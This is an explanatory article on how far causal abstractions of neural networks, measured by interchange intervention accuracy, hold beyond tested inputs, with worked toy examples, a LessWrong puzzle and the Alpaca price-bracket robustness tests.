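# How far a causal abstraction of a neural network holds beyond the inputs it was tested on

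## What interchange intervention accuracy measures, and on which inputs

A neural network turns an input into an output through several layers of numbers, called activations. Training sets the arithmetic that links one layer to the next, but the resulting calculation is hard for people to understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe this calculation in simpler terms. One precise form of description is a causal abstraction, which is the claim that the network carries out a particular human-readable algorithm, in the sense that changing a quantity in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have the same effect on the output. Researchers test this claim by swapping internal states between inputs and checking whether the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for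 which it does.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over inputs that the researchers chose. People usually want a causal abstraction to describe the network on untested inputs, since on tested ones they could look at what the network did. The usefulness of IIA therefore depends heavily on which inputs are included in the average.

### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, plus a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a chosen value and leaves the other rules unchanged, so it can affect only that variable and those that depend on it.

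One system can have both a detailed causal model and a coarse one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the El Niño climate pattern as an example. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of points across the equatorial Pacific. The coarse model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and many different wind fields correspond to the same value of the wind variable.

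A trained network is already a detailed causal model, with one variable per neuron and rules set by the weights. It is also far better suited to experiments than a natural system such as the Pacific Ocean, because researchers can read and set every one of its variables exactly (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*).

The coarse description of a network is its high-level model, the simple algorithm written as a causal model with named variables. An alignment map connects the two levels. For each variable of the high-level model, the map picks out the part of the network's internal state that stands for it, and it fixes which activations count as which value. It ignores any neurons left over. (The name has nothing to do with "AI alignment", the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend.)

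The high-level model is an exact causal abstraction of the network if two routes always end in the same place. On one route, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state into high-level terms. On the other, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention first and runs the high-level model. With N for the network, H for the high-level model, x for an input and i for an intervention:

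`translate( N(x) under i )  =  H( translate(x) ) under translate(i)`

This has to hold for every input and for every intervention that the map can translate. A single exception is enough to break it.

### One swap, step by step

An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab works through the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S1. The alignment map matches S1 with L3, a hidden state of the network. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base and a source.

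1. Run the high-level model on the base, [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source, [4, 5, 6]. Now S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base again with S1 forced to 9, the value from the source. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations at L3.
5. Run the network on the base with the recorded activations written into L3, and see whether it outputs 14.

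The run on the source supplies the pattern of activations at L3 that means "nine", so nobody has to work it out. The output of 14 is informative because the swap would give 13 if L3 held the sum of the first and third numbers, and the output would stay at 9 if the network didn't use L3.

One success is one piece of evidence. IIA collects many. Write b for the base, s for the source, V for the high-level variable, Z for the matching part of the network, and P for the distribution from which the researchers draw their pairs:

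`IIA(P)  =  E over (b, s) from P of  1[ N(b; Z ← Z(s)) = H(b; V ← V(s)) ]`

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree after the swap and 0 if they differ, and E takes the average. When P gives equal weight to every ordered pair of possible inputs and IIA is 1, the high-level model with V as its only intermediate variable is an exact abstraction of the network. One can rarely check this in full. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a toy task whose inputs are four shapes, each of three kinds, so there are only 81 inputs. Even so, there are 6,561 swaps with one source for each variable, and 531,441 swaps with two sources. For a language model, exhaustive checking is infeasible, so researchers sample.

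### A network that is always right and scores 81.25%

Swaps can expose things that ordinary testing misses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is logical AND: the inputs p and q are each true (1) or false (0), and the output should be true only if both are. The high-level model copies p into a variable V1, copies q into V2, and takes the AND of the copies. The network has two hidden neurons:

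`H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q`

`H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q`

`output = H1 + H2 − 1, which counts as true if positive`

The network outputs 0.05 for (true, true) and −0.5, −0.45 and −1 for the other three inputs, so it is correct on all four possible inputs.

With V1 now matched to H1 and V2 to H2, four bases, four sources and two variables give 32 interchange interventions. One of them uses (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and replaces the base's value of V1 with the source's. In the high-level model, V1 becomes true, V2 stays true, and the output becomes true. In the network, H1 becomes 0.45, H2 stays at 0.5, and the output is −0.05, which is false. Six of the 32 interventions fail in this way, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

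The failures occur because the weights give each hidden neuron a small contribution from the other input, and the total exceeds the threshold only when both contributions are present. Both are always present when the inputs are (true, true), so ordinary runs don't reveal this dependence. Four of the six failures produce an output of exactly 0, so the published 81.25% depends on counting 0 as false. Counting it as true would give 93.75%. The same paper trains the network for one step on a swapped state, using the high-level model's output as the target. This changes the weights slightly, and all 32 interventions then succeed, while the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

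### Learning the alignment map

A low score can also result from a poorly chosen map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding a better map, and illustrates it with another AND network. This one rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of its two hidden neurons, adds them, and outputs true if the sum exceeds 1.8. It too is right on all four inputs. If V1 and V2 are each mapped to one neuron, 30 of the 32 interventions succeed. If the swaps are instead made in coordinates rotated back by 20 degrees, with V1 and V2 each mapped to one of the new axes, all 32 succeed, although the network itself is unchanged.

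DAS looks for such a rotation R automatically. To carry out a swap it rotates the hidden state h of the base and that of the source, takes the coordinates assigned to V from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the mixture back:

`new state  =  R⁻¹( rest of R·h(b)  +  V-part of R·h(s) )`

It then adjusts R by gradient descent, in many small steps that each lower a loss, while the network and the high-level model stay frozen:

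`Loss(R)  =  sum over (b, s) of  CE( H(b; V ← V(s)),  N(b; V-part ← source) )`

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the network puts high probability on the output that the high-level model gives for the same swap. With several variables, each has its own source. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates per variable, and the search finds the rest of the alignment.

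This brings the choice of inputs in twice, once in finding R and once in scoring it. The inputs on which researchers find a map, together with the rule for pairing them, are its fitting distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are shifted inputs. In the paper that introduced DAS, the main result tables give IIA on the training data, that is, on the same interventions that shaped the rotation. Geiger and colleagues did check the networks' ordinary accuracy on separate test data. A perfect IIA in those tables therefore shows that a good rotation exists for the fitting interventions, and it says less about others. (Rotations are a fairly restricted family, too; more flexible alignment maps can reach high scores even on networks that have learned nothing.)

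### Three choices inside the score

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of their theory paper, treat IIA as a special case of a general score that has the distribution of interventions one expects as an explicit parameter. Papers often leave this distribution implicit when they report scores, but changing it can change the score substantially.

IIA depends on which inputs are tested. In the leaky AND network, testing only (true, true) and (false, false) gives eight interventions, all of which succeed, so IIA is 100%. With only (true, false) and (false, true), two of the eight fail and IIA is 75%. The network's IIA over all inputs is 81.25%, but a researcher who had only the first sample would not see any of the failures.

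How inputs are paired as base and source has a separate effect on IIA. If every input serves as its own source, a swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note, so the leaky network again scores 100%. Less extreme pairings can make the test nearly as weak. In the adding network, take [1, 3, 5] as the base and [2, 2, 8] as the source. S1 is 4 in both, so the high-level model predicts no change, and a map that assigns S1 to an unused part of the network passes the test. If half of the pairs are like this, that useless map scores at least 50%.

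The last choice is which variables to swap and where in the network to look for them. The DAS paper illustrates this with a task involving two pairs of objects, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. Three high-level models solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second computes only whether the left pair matches, and the third stores the first object until the end. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS with its largest subspace gave these models IIAs of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.52 in the first layer. In the third layer, the IIAs were 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, where chance is 0.50. IIA therefore depends on the high-level model and the map as well as the network.

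Even a perfect score does not establish which variable the states represent. In the same paper's second experiment, on BERT (a language model from 2018), DAS found states in layer 9 that behaved with 100% IIA like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The researchers could then split that subspace almost perfectly (0.98) into parts that stored the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore stored the words, from which later layers could work out the relation, but the swaps in the first test could not distinguish this from storing the relation itself.

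### The same network at 0.88 and at 0.55

An invented case shows how far the score can move through the mix of inputs alone. Suppose a language model receives short and long prompts, and a fixed alignment map has an agreement rate of 0.99 when base and source are both short. In all other cases, with at least one long prompt, it is 0.4. Let p be the share of short prompts and draw base and source independently. Both are short with probability p², so

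`IIA  =  0.99·p²  +  0.4·(1 − p²)`

With 90% short prompts that is 0.81 × 0.99 + 0.19 × 0.4, or about 0.88. With 50% it is 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.4, or about 0.55. The network is the same and so is the map. Another researcher who pairs short prompts only with short ones and long only with long would get yet other numbers:

| Share of short prompts | Base and source independent | Short with short, long with long |
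|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Going the other way, from the score back to the agreement rates, is impossible. A second network might agree with its high-level model on 88% of swaps whatever the length of the prompts. At 90% short prompts the two networks look identical, and at 50% one of them has dropped by a third while the other has not moved. A table of IIA by length would have separated them immediately. But that only helps if somebody suspects that length matters, and the property that changes in deployment may be one that nobody thought to tabulate. (A bound on the possible fall needs some assumption about how the inputs will shift.)

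### Two measures that average differently

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern wanted to say how well a coarse causal model approximates a detailed one. Their exact definition requires the two models to agree in every context, meaning every setting of the variables outside the model, and under every allowed intervention. They restrict the interventions because some have no sensible translation. They give the example of the ideal gas law, where it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

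For the approximate version, they take the maximum distance between the two models' results over the interventions, rather than the average, according to Geiger and colleagues' summary. An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows the difference. It compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits, which differ by 10 when the digits carry, as in 7 + 5, and by 0 otherwise. If all digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 digit pairs carry, so the average error is 4.5, while the maximum is 10. Someone who tested only digits from 0 to 4 would find zero error on both measures.

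The maximum distance over the allowed interventions is useful when inputs may shift, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. If the allowed interventions include long prompts, making long prompts more common cannot worsen the result. But when outputs are scored only as right or wrong, a single failed swap makes the maximum 1. The prompt example therefore gets the worst possible score on short prompts alone, even though 99% of swaps there succeed. Sampling helps little, because it gives only a lower bound on the maximum. The maximum also covers only the inputs that the allowed interventions include.

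Causal scrubbing is closer to IIA. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis about the network is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3. Then that part's activations for inputs starting with 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. The algorithm draws a reference input from a dataset and works backwards from the output. Where a part of the network corresponds to a variable in the hypothesis, the algorithm replaces its activation with one from a random input on which the variable has the same value as on the reference input. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from any random input. The researcher then compares the scrambled network's average performance with the original's.

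The averages here are taken over the dataset and over random replacements drawn from it, so a shift in the inputs affects the result just as it affects IIA. Performance is also averaged before it is compared, so a gain on some inputs can offset a loss on others.

On the leaky AND network, the scrambled network is right 81.25% of the time under both methods when all four inputs are equally likely. When the dataset contains only (true, false) and (false, true), scrubbing gives 100% and IIA gives 75%. The swaps that failed under IIA combined a true p from one input with a true q from the other. Scrubbing never creates that combination, because both values have to match a single reference input and no input in the dataset has both true. Whether this is a defect depends on the use. Redwood Research set out to explain a behaviour on a given dataset, and the hypothesis does explain it on those two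 inputs. For inputs outside the dataset, IIA's 75% would have been a more useful warning.

Much of the work with such tests uses indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers have proposed a circuit for this task, which is a subset of the model's components that is supposed to produce the answer. They tested the circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with their averages.

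### Right answers, right predictions, right states

When the inputs shift, it is easy to run together three things that can go wrong separately.

**Does the network still answer correctly?** Ordinary test accuracy settles this, and no high-level model is needed.

**Does the high-level model still predict the network?** If a network that adds numbers and its high-level model both omit carries in long sums, the high-level model predicts the network's wrong answers and remains a good description of it. A network can also keep answering correctly after it has switched to a method that the high-level model does not contain. Comparing the two models' outputs on the new inputs without any swap is a partial check, because different methods can produce the same outputs.

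Only swaps test whether the alignment map still picks out the right states. The rotated AND network was right on all four inputs, and its high-level model predicted all four outputs. Yet the map that assigned each variable to one neuron failed on two of 32 swaps, while the rotated map failed on none.

If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) falls on shifted inputs, the network may have stopped running the high-level model's algorithm, or it may run the same algorithm but store the variable somewhere else. To help distinguish these cases, researchers can fit a new map on the shifted inputs and see whether IIA recovers. If it does, that is some evidence that the variable has only moved, although the recovered score applies to a new map, fitted on different inputs. In either case, anyone who relied on the old map to monitor the network would have been reading the wrong states.

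## A two-input model in which a wrong explanation passes every test

Testing the leaky AND network on all of its inputs produced six failed swaps, which were enough to expose the leak. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a model so simple that anyone can see how it works, and an explanation that attributes its output to the wrong input. On the inputs the post allows, this explanation is an exact causal abstraction and no swap fails.

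### The model and its wrong explanation

The model M has two inputs, X1 and X2, each of which is 0 or 1. Its other three variables are copies, and X5 is the output:

`X3 = X1`

`X4 = X2`

`X5 = X3`

Nothing reads X4, so X2 has no effect on the output. The post assumes that only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, so X1 and X2 are always equal.

The high-level model M* is a chain of three variables, where Y1 is the input and Y3 the output:

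`Y2 = Y1`

`Y3 = Y2`

This describes M well if Y1 stands for X1. The post instead matches Y1 with X2, using this alignment map:

`translate(x1, x2, x3, x4, x5)  =  (x2, x3, x5)`

Read through this map, M* is the claim that X2 causes the output, which is false.

To test the claim, one also needs an implementation of each intervention on M*, meaning the change to M that corresponds to it. The post intervenes only on the intermediate variable. Setting Y2 to some value corresponds to setting X3 to that value, and doing nothing corresponds to doing nothing. M* is then a valid abstraction if M's translated state matches the state of M* in every case. With two inputs and three interventions there are six cases:

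| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention on M* | Implementation on M | Resulting state of M | Translated | Resulting state of M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Y2 set to 0 | X3 set to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Y2 set to 1 | X3 set to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | none | none | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
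| (1, 1) | Y2 set to 0 | X3 set to 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | Y2 set to 1 | X3 set to 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The last two columns match in every row, so the wrong explanation passes.

On the input (1, 0), M ends in the state (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and outputs 1. The map passes X2's value, 0, to M*, which ends in (0, 0, 0) and predicts an output of 0. M* is also wrong on (0, 1), where M outputs 0 and M* predicts 1.

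Setting Y2 by hand would not have revealed this even on the unequal inputs, because it cuts off Y1, the only wrongly matched variable, from the output. Interchange interventions do reveal it. When X3 takes its value from a source input, M outputs the source's X1, while M* predicts the source's X2, so the swap succeeds exactly when these values are equal. IIA is 100% on the two equal inputs, 50% on all four inputs weighted equally, and 0% on the two unequal ones. With Y1 matched to X1, IIA is 100% in all three cases.

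### What the definition leaves out

The puzzle allows only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X2 cannot be changed alone. If it could, a single experiment would refute the explanation, because setting X2 to 1 from (0, 0) leaves M's output at 0, while M* predicts 1. For readers who find this restriction odd, the post suggests treating X1 and X2 as a single variable with the two values (0, 0) and (1, 1). Changing X2 alone is then not an intervention on the model.

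The post's author thinks that other formalizations have the same problem, including the exact transformation that Geiger and colleagues define in their theory of causal abstraction. In that definition, the functions that translate states and interventions can be partial (undefined in some cases), and the two models have to agree only on interventions that have a translation. The definition therefore allows someone to leave out every intervention that makes the inputs unequal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that constructive abstraction, a stricter relation in which each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables, is similarly limited to interventions constrained by what happens in the model on its input space.

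On the two permitted inputs, "take the value of X1" and "take the value of X2" are also the same function, so no test confined to those inputs can distinguish them, however many swaps it includes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be fitted to any network if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. Requiring a simple map doesn't help here, though, because the map in this puzzle just reads off three variables.

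### Breaking any abstraction on input n + 1

In the two-input model, an irrelevant input happens to match the relevant one. A comment on the post gives a more general construction that works without this coincidence, and the author restates it in a reply.

Suppose M* is a valid abstraction of some model M on the inputs 1 to n. Build a second model, M+, that is the same as M except for the rule of its output variable:

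`output of M+  =  output of M,  if the input is between 1 and n`

`output of M+  =  x,  if the input is n + 1 or more`

The value x can be anything that does not translate into M*'s prediction for input n + 1. Such a value has to exist, because if every output of the network translated into the same high-level value, no output could contradict M*. M+ agrees with M on all n inputs, but M* is not a valid abstraction of M+ once input n + 1 is included.

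For example, let M and M* both double their input and then add 1, and let n be 1,000. M+ does the same for inputs up to 1,000 but outputs 0 for any larger input. There are a million ways to pair the first 1,000 inputs as base and source, and swapping the doubled number succeeds in all of them. On input 1,001, M* predicts 2,003 but M+ outputs 0. Adding this input to the test set lowers IIA only to 99.9%, because swaps fail only when 1,001 is the base, which is the case in 1,001 of the 1,002,001 pairs. If every base in the test set is above 1,000, IIA is 0%.

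In the commenter's own version, the network takes an additional input, an index. The index has no effect up to n, but above n the network adds 1 to all its results. The abstraction therefore breaks if a tested input's index is changed to n + 1, a value no test had used.

A procedure that uses only runs and swaps on the n tested inputs cannot reliably certify that the abstraction holds on input n + 1. It gets the same data from M and M+, so it must certify both or neither, and if it certifies both, it is wrong about M+. Certifying the abstraction beyond the tested inputs requires either an assumption that excludes networks like M+ or another kind of evidence, such as the weights, which would contain the extra rule even if no test had triggered it.

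Someone has to design M+ after the test, knowing which inputs the test covered, so the example does not show that training produces networks like it. The same construction works against ordinary test accuracy and any other inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The post's author calls the result unsurprising and concludes that interpretability researchers should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

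### Which of two equal inputs a trained network uses

The equal-inputs puzzle is closer to what happens in training than M+ is. *Shortcut learning* is a network's reliance on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the object's location indicated its category. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers controlled for location.

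Here, location corresponds to X1 and shape to X2. Suppose someone proposed that the network recognises shapes, and ran swaps only between pictures in which shape and location go together. They could find a state that behaves just as a "star or moon" variable should, but the swaps would succeed because the state carries the location.

When two features predict the answer equally well, that alone doesn't tell us which one a network will use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites earlier cases in which networks systematically relied on one of two equally predictive features, or even on the less predictive one. The paper introduces the term *availability* for whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictive value would suggest. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes one case mathematically. A two-layer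 network has to learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, from data that also contain a simpler feature correlated with the answer. During training, the simpler feature competes with the XOR signal and eventually suppresses it. This result covers only one small network and one training method, but it means that a researcher who assumes the network learned the intended feature may well be wrong.

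The remedy in the toy model is to run it on (1, 0). *Position* (2026), which argues that AI research should study training dynamics, proposes a general form of this test, in which an interpretation that identifies a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that keep the mechanism and break the competing shortcuts. This is good advice, but somebody has to think of the shortcut first. That is easy with two binary inputs, but in a language model, the features that always occur together in the test prompts may be ones nobody has listed.

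### Whether the explanation is already wrong on equal inputs

The post makes two claims, and its author considers only the second important. The first is that causal abstractions do not guarantee generalization, meaning correct predictions on new inputs. The author thinks people underappreciate this but sees no reason to have expected such a guarantee. The second claim is that an abstraction can misrepresent how the model works even on the inputs where it passed the tests.

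The post distinguishes an algorithm's extensional properties, which are the outputs it gives for each input, from its intensional properties, which concern how it computes them. It argues that interpretability is supposed to discover the intensional properties and use them to predict the extensional ones. This is its reply to the objection that M* is a perfectly good abstraction on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where M and M* agree extensionally. Someone who finds that a network adds its two inputs can predict its output for any pair of numbers, but someone who accepts M* with the wrong map will think that X2 drives the output and will mispredict the output for the first unequal pair.

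This argument uses an unequal input to show the mistake, which makes the main claim look like a restatement of the lesser one. But the argument doesn't need that input. In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, one variable directly depends on another if changing the second changes the first for some setting of the remaining variables. In M, X3 directly depends on X1 and not on X2, whichever inputs occur. So when M runs on (1, 1), X1 produces the output and X2 does not, and an explanation that credits X2 is false of that run.

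One can defend the abstraction by treating the two inputs as a single variable. The map then sends (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1, and M* means only that the inputs' common value determines the output, which is true. The idea that X2 in particular is responsible comes from how the map is written. On this reading the abstraction is incomplete rather than false, but it still doesn't identify which input matters, which is what people would want to learn from a mechanistic explanation.

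Geiger, Harding and Icard do not discuss the puzzle, but their position is relevant to it. They hold that for one precisely delimited behaviour of one system, it is hard to see what more one could demand than a causal abstraction. They add that researchers are almost never in that situation, because they observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do beyond it. They trace the feeling that a system doesn't "really" implement an algorithm to intuitions about good explanation, and a good explanation of an ability is most helpful when it predicts new cases.

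Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child knows up from down but fails when arrows replace the faces, they would conclude that the child's internal state represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. They have the same worry about DAS and similar methods, which may find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

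On that view, calling M* wrong on (1, 1) mostly means that it will fail on (1, 0). The post's author accepts that faithful explanation and generalization are closely related, but does not reduce one to the other. This disagreement matters little for predicting outputs, since both sides expect the wrong map to fail once the inputs differ. It matters more when an explanation has a condition attached.

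### Attaching the condition "the inputs are equal"

One commenter on the post wants to keep explanations that hold only on narrow distributions. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work with high probability on typical inputs but that an adversary can easily break, and explaining the typical case is useful. The commenter proposes stating the conditions under which each such explanation holds. For M*, the condition would be "x1 = x2".

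The author replies that the condition is sufficient for M* to make correct predictions, but not for M* to be a good mechanistic explanation of M on those inputs.

The condition works as a safeguard for predictions. Anyone can check a new input against it, so for (1, 0) they would know not to rely on M* instead of making an error without noticing. The corresponding condition for M+, that the input is at most n, would work the same way.

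The condition does not help identify what causes the output. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and someone wants to stop M from outputting 1. According to M* and its map, setting X2 to 0 should work, but M still outputs 1. The condition prevents this mistaken prediction only because setting X2 alone makes the inputs unequal, and M* no longer applies to unequal inputs. But X1 and X2 differ only in what happens when one changes without the other, so under this condition the explanation can never cover that difference. The commenter's proposal is enough for forecasting outputs within the explanation's range, but the author's objection is right for someone who wants to know which part of the input to change.

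Finding the condition is a separate problem. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern of successful and failed swaps to find the region of inputs where an explanation is faithful. But in this puzzle every swap between permitted inputs succeeds, so the results give a researcher no reason to write "x1 = x2".

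## Price comparison in Alpaca: one alignment map tried on new prompts

In the two-input puzzle, a wrong alignment map passed every permitted swap and failed as soon as the inputs differed. Researchers can test for this in a real language model by fitting a map on one set of prompts, freezing it, and measuring its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on prompts of another kind. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test like this on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters.

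### The task and four candidate algorithms

Each prompt contains an instruction to say yes only if an item costs between two amounts, for example 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price. All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The researchers kept the gap between the two bounds at 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors with smaller or larger gaps. With gaps in this range, Alpaca answers 85% of prompts correctly.

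Wu and colleagues proposed four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly:

- Left boundary has one true-or-false variable for whether the price is above the lower bound. The output rule then checks the upper bound.
- Left and right boundary has two such variables, one for each bound, and outputs yes if both are true.
- Midpoint distance computes the middle of the bracket, then compares the price's distance from it with half the bracket's width.
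- Bracket identity stores the two bounds together as one variable, and the output rule checks the price against them.

These models always give the same answers on ordinary prompts, but they can predict different answers after a swap. Suppose the base has a price of 1.50 and a bracket from 2.50 to 7.50, while the source has a price of 9.50 and a bracket from 3.50 to 8.50. The answer is no for both, because the first price is too low and the second too high. If the swap copies the left-boundary variable from the source, the base's price counts as above the lower bound. It is also below the base's upper bound, so the left-boundary model predicts yes. If the swap copies the bracket-identity variable instead, the price of 1.50 is compared with the bracket from 3.50 to 8.50, so the bracket-identity model still predicts no.

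### How Boundless DAS sets the size of a subspace

With ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS), the experimenter has to choose how many rotated coordinates stand for each variable. Each of Alpaca's states has 4,096 coordinates, so trying every size would take thousands of searches. Wu and colleagues therefore introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It numbers the rotated coordinates and gives each variable a stretch of them between two adjustable boundaries. A weight determines how much of coordinate k comes from the source:

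`weight(k)  =  sigmoid( (k − start) / β )  ×  sigmoid( (end − k) / β )`

`new state  =  R⁻¹( (1 − weight)·R·h(b)  +  weight·R·h(s) )`

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is high inside the stretch and low outside it. β sets how blurred the boundaries are. They must start blurred because gradient descent can only move a boundary if a small move changes the loss. Training then lowers β from 50 to 0.1. For a stretch from 0 to 100, coordinate 50 initially takes 53% of its value from the source and coordinate 150 takes 26%. By the end, these shares are 100% and 0%.

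For the final test, the researchers round all weights to 0 or 1, which makes the swap an ordinary DAS swap. In successful searches, each variable needed only 5–10% of the state. In failed ones, the stretch of the state assigned to the variable shrank to nothing. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still presents the method as the alternative to a manual search over sizes.

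The rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable parameters, and the training set had 20,000 examples, so a map could easily fit chance patterns in those examples. Wu and colleagues checked for this by computing IIA on 1,000 separate examples from the same distribution. They fitted maps at seven layers and at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three runs.

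### Two of the four algorithms fit

The highest IIA at any layer and token clearly separates the four high-level models:

| High-level model | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The high-level models are always right and Alpaca is right 85% of the time, so an IIA much above 0.85 is unlikely, though possible because a swap sometimes puts Alpaca in a better state than the one it had. The two boundary models fit about as well as Alpaca's errors allow, while the other two fit only slightly better than a random rotation. Alpaca seems to finish the boundary checks by about layer 10, shortly after the price in the prompt, and later copies the results to the final token.

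### The frozen map on changed prompts

For the first robustness test, Wu and colleagues refitted the left-boundary map on prompts with a single bracket, from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and IIA was 0.94. They then froze the rotation and changed the bracket to 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, and IIA was 0.95. This is good evidence that the map captures more than a fixed price threshold. A subspace that only encoded whether the price exceeded 5.49 would have failed, because nearly every price in the new bracket is below that.

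The two scores are not quite comparable, because the new bracket makes the test easier. If prices are evenly spread, pairs are random and the model is always right, a map to an unused part of the network would score about 0.59 on the first bracket and 0.74 on the second. An IIA of 0.95 is well above both, but by a smaller margin on the new bracket.

The bracket test also includes a map refitted on the first bracket. Across layers and tokens, its IIAs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the original left-boundary map, which shows that a new search finds the variable in the same places. The original map could still have failed on those prompts, because two maps at the same layer and token can pick out different subspaces. The evidence for transfer is that the frozen rotation scored 0.95 on the second bracket.

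The next two tests used the left-and-right-boundary map and again tried existing alignments on new prompts. In one, the researchers put one of 20 irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights," in front of the instruction, which also moved the price to a different position in the input. In the other, the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The paper's text gives drops in IIA of 2% and 1%, but its results table shows IIA falling from 0.86 to 0.83 in both tests.

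| Change | IIA before | IIA after | Alpaca's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New price bracket | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant sentence in front | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "True" and "False" as answers | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

With the new answer words, IIA fell noticeably in the last few layers at the final token. Wu and colleagues think the states there combine the boundary checks with the answer word. If so, a map fitted there to "yes" and "no" would partly be a map of those words.

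The highest IIA does not show this local failure because it is the maximum over all layers and tokens in each condition, so the scores before and after a change may come from different places. Anyone monitoring Alpaca with such a map would have to choose a layer and token in advance, and could do worse than the table suggests. With the irrelevant sentences, the pattern of IIAs had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, so a good choice would probably have stayed good. With "True" and "False", the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

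IIA fell furthest in a test that kept the prompt format the same. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, the left-and-right-boundary model had an IIA of 0.71, compared with 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, so the abstraction describes Alpaca less well on the prompts it gets wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that 0.71 is still far above Alpaca's accuracy on these prompts, which is 0 by construction, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer.

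The researchers also ran Boundless DAS on a network with Alpaca's architecture and random weights. In its first layer they found maps with an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer. These maps had an IIA of 0 on all the robustness checks. The checks can therefore detect a map that fits by accident, although these maps were hardly better than a constant answer even before the checks.

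### What the changes left alone

Every new prompt still asked whether a price lay between two bounds. The researchers changed one thing at a time and chose changes that shouldn't disrupt an abstract true-or-false variable. Alpaca's accuracy also stayed at or above 84% in all three tests. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the map still holds when the model starts to fail or when the same comparison comes up in a different task.

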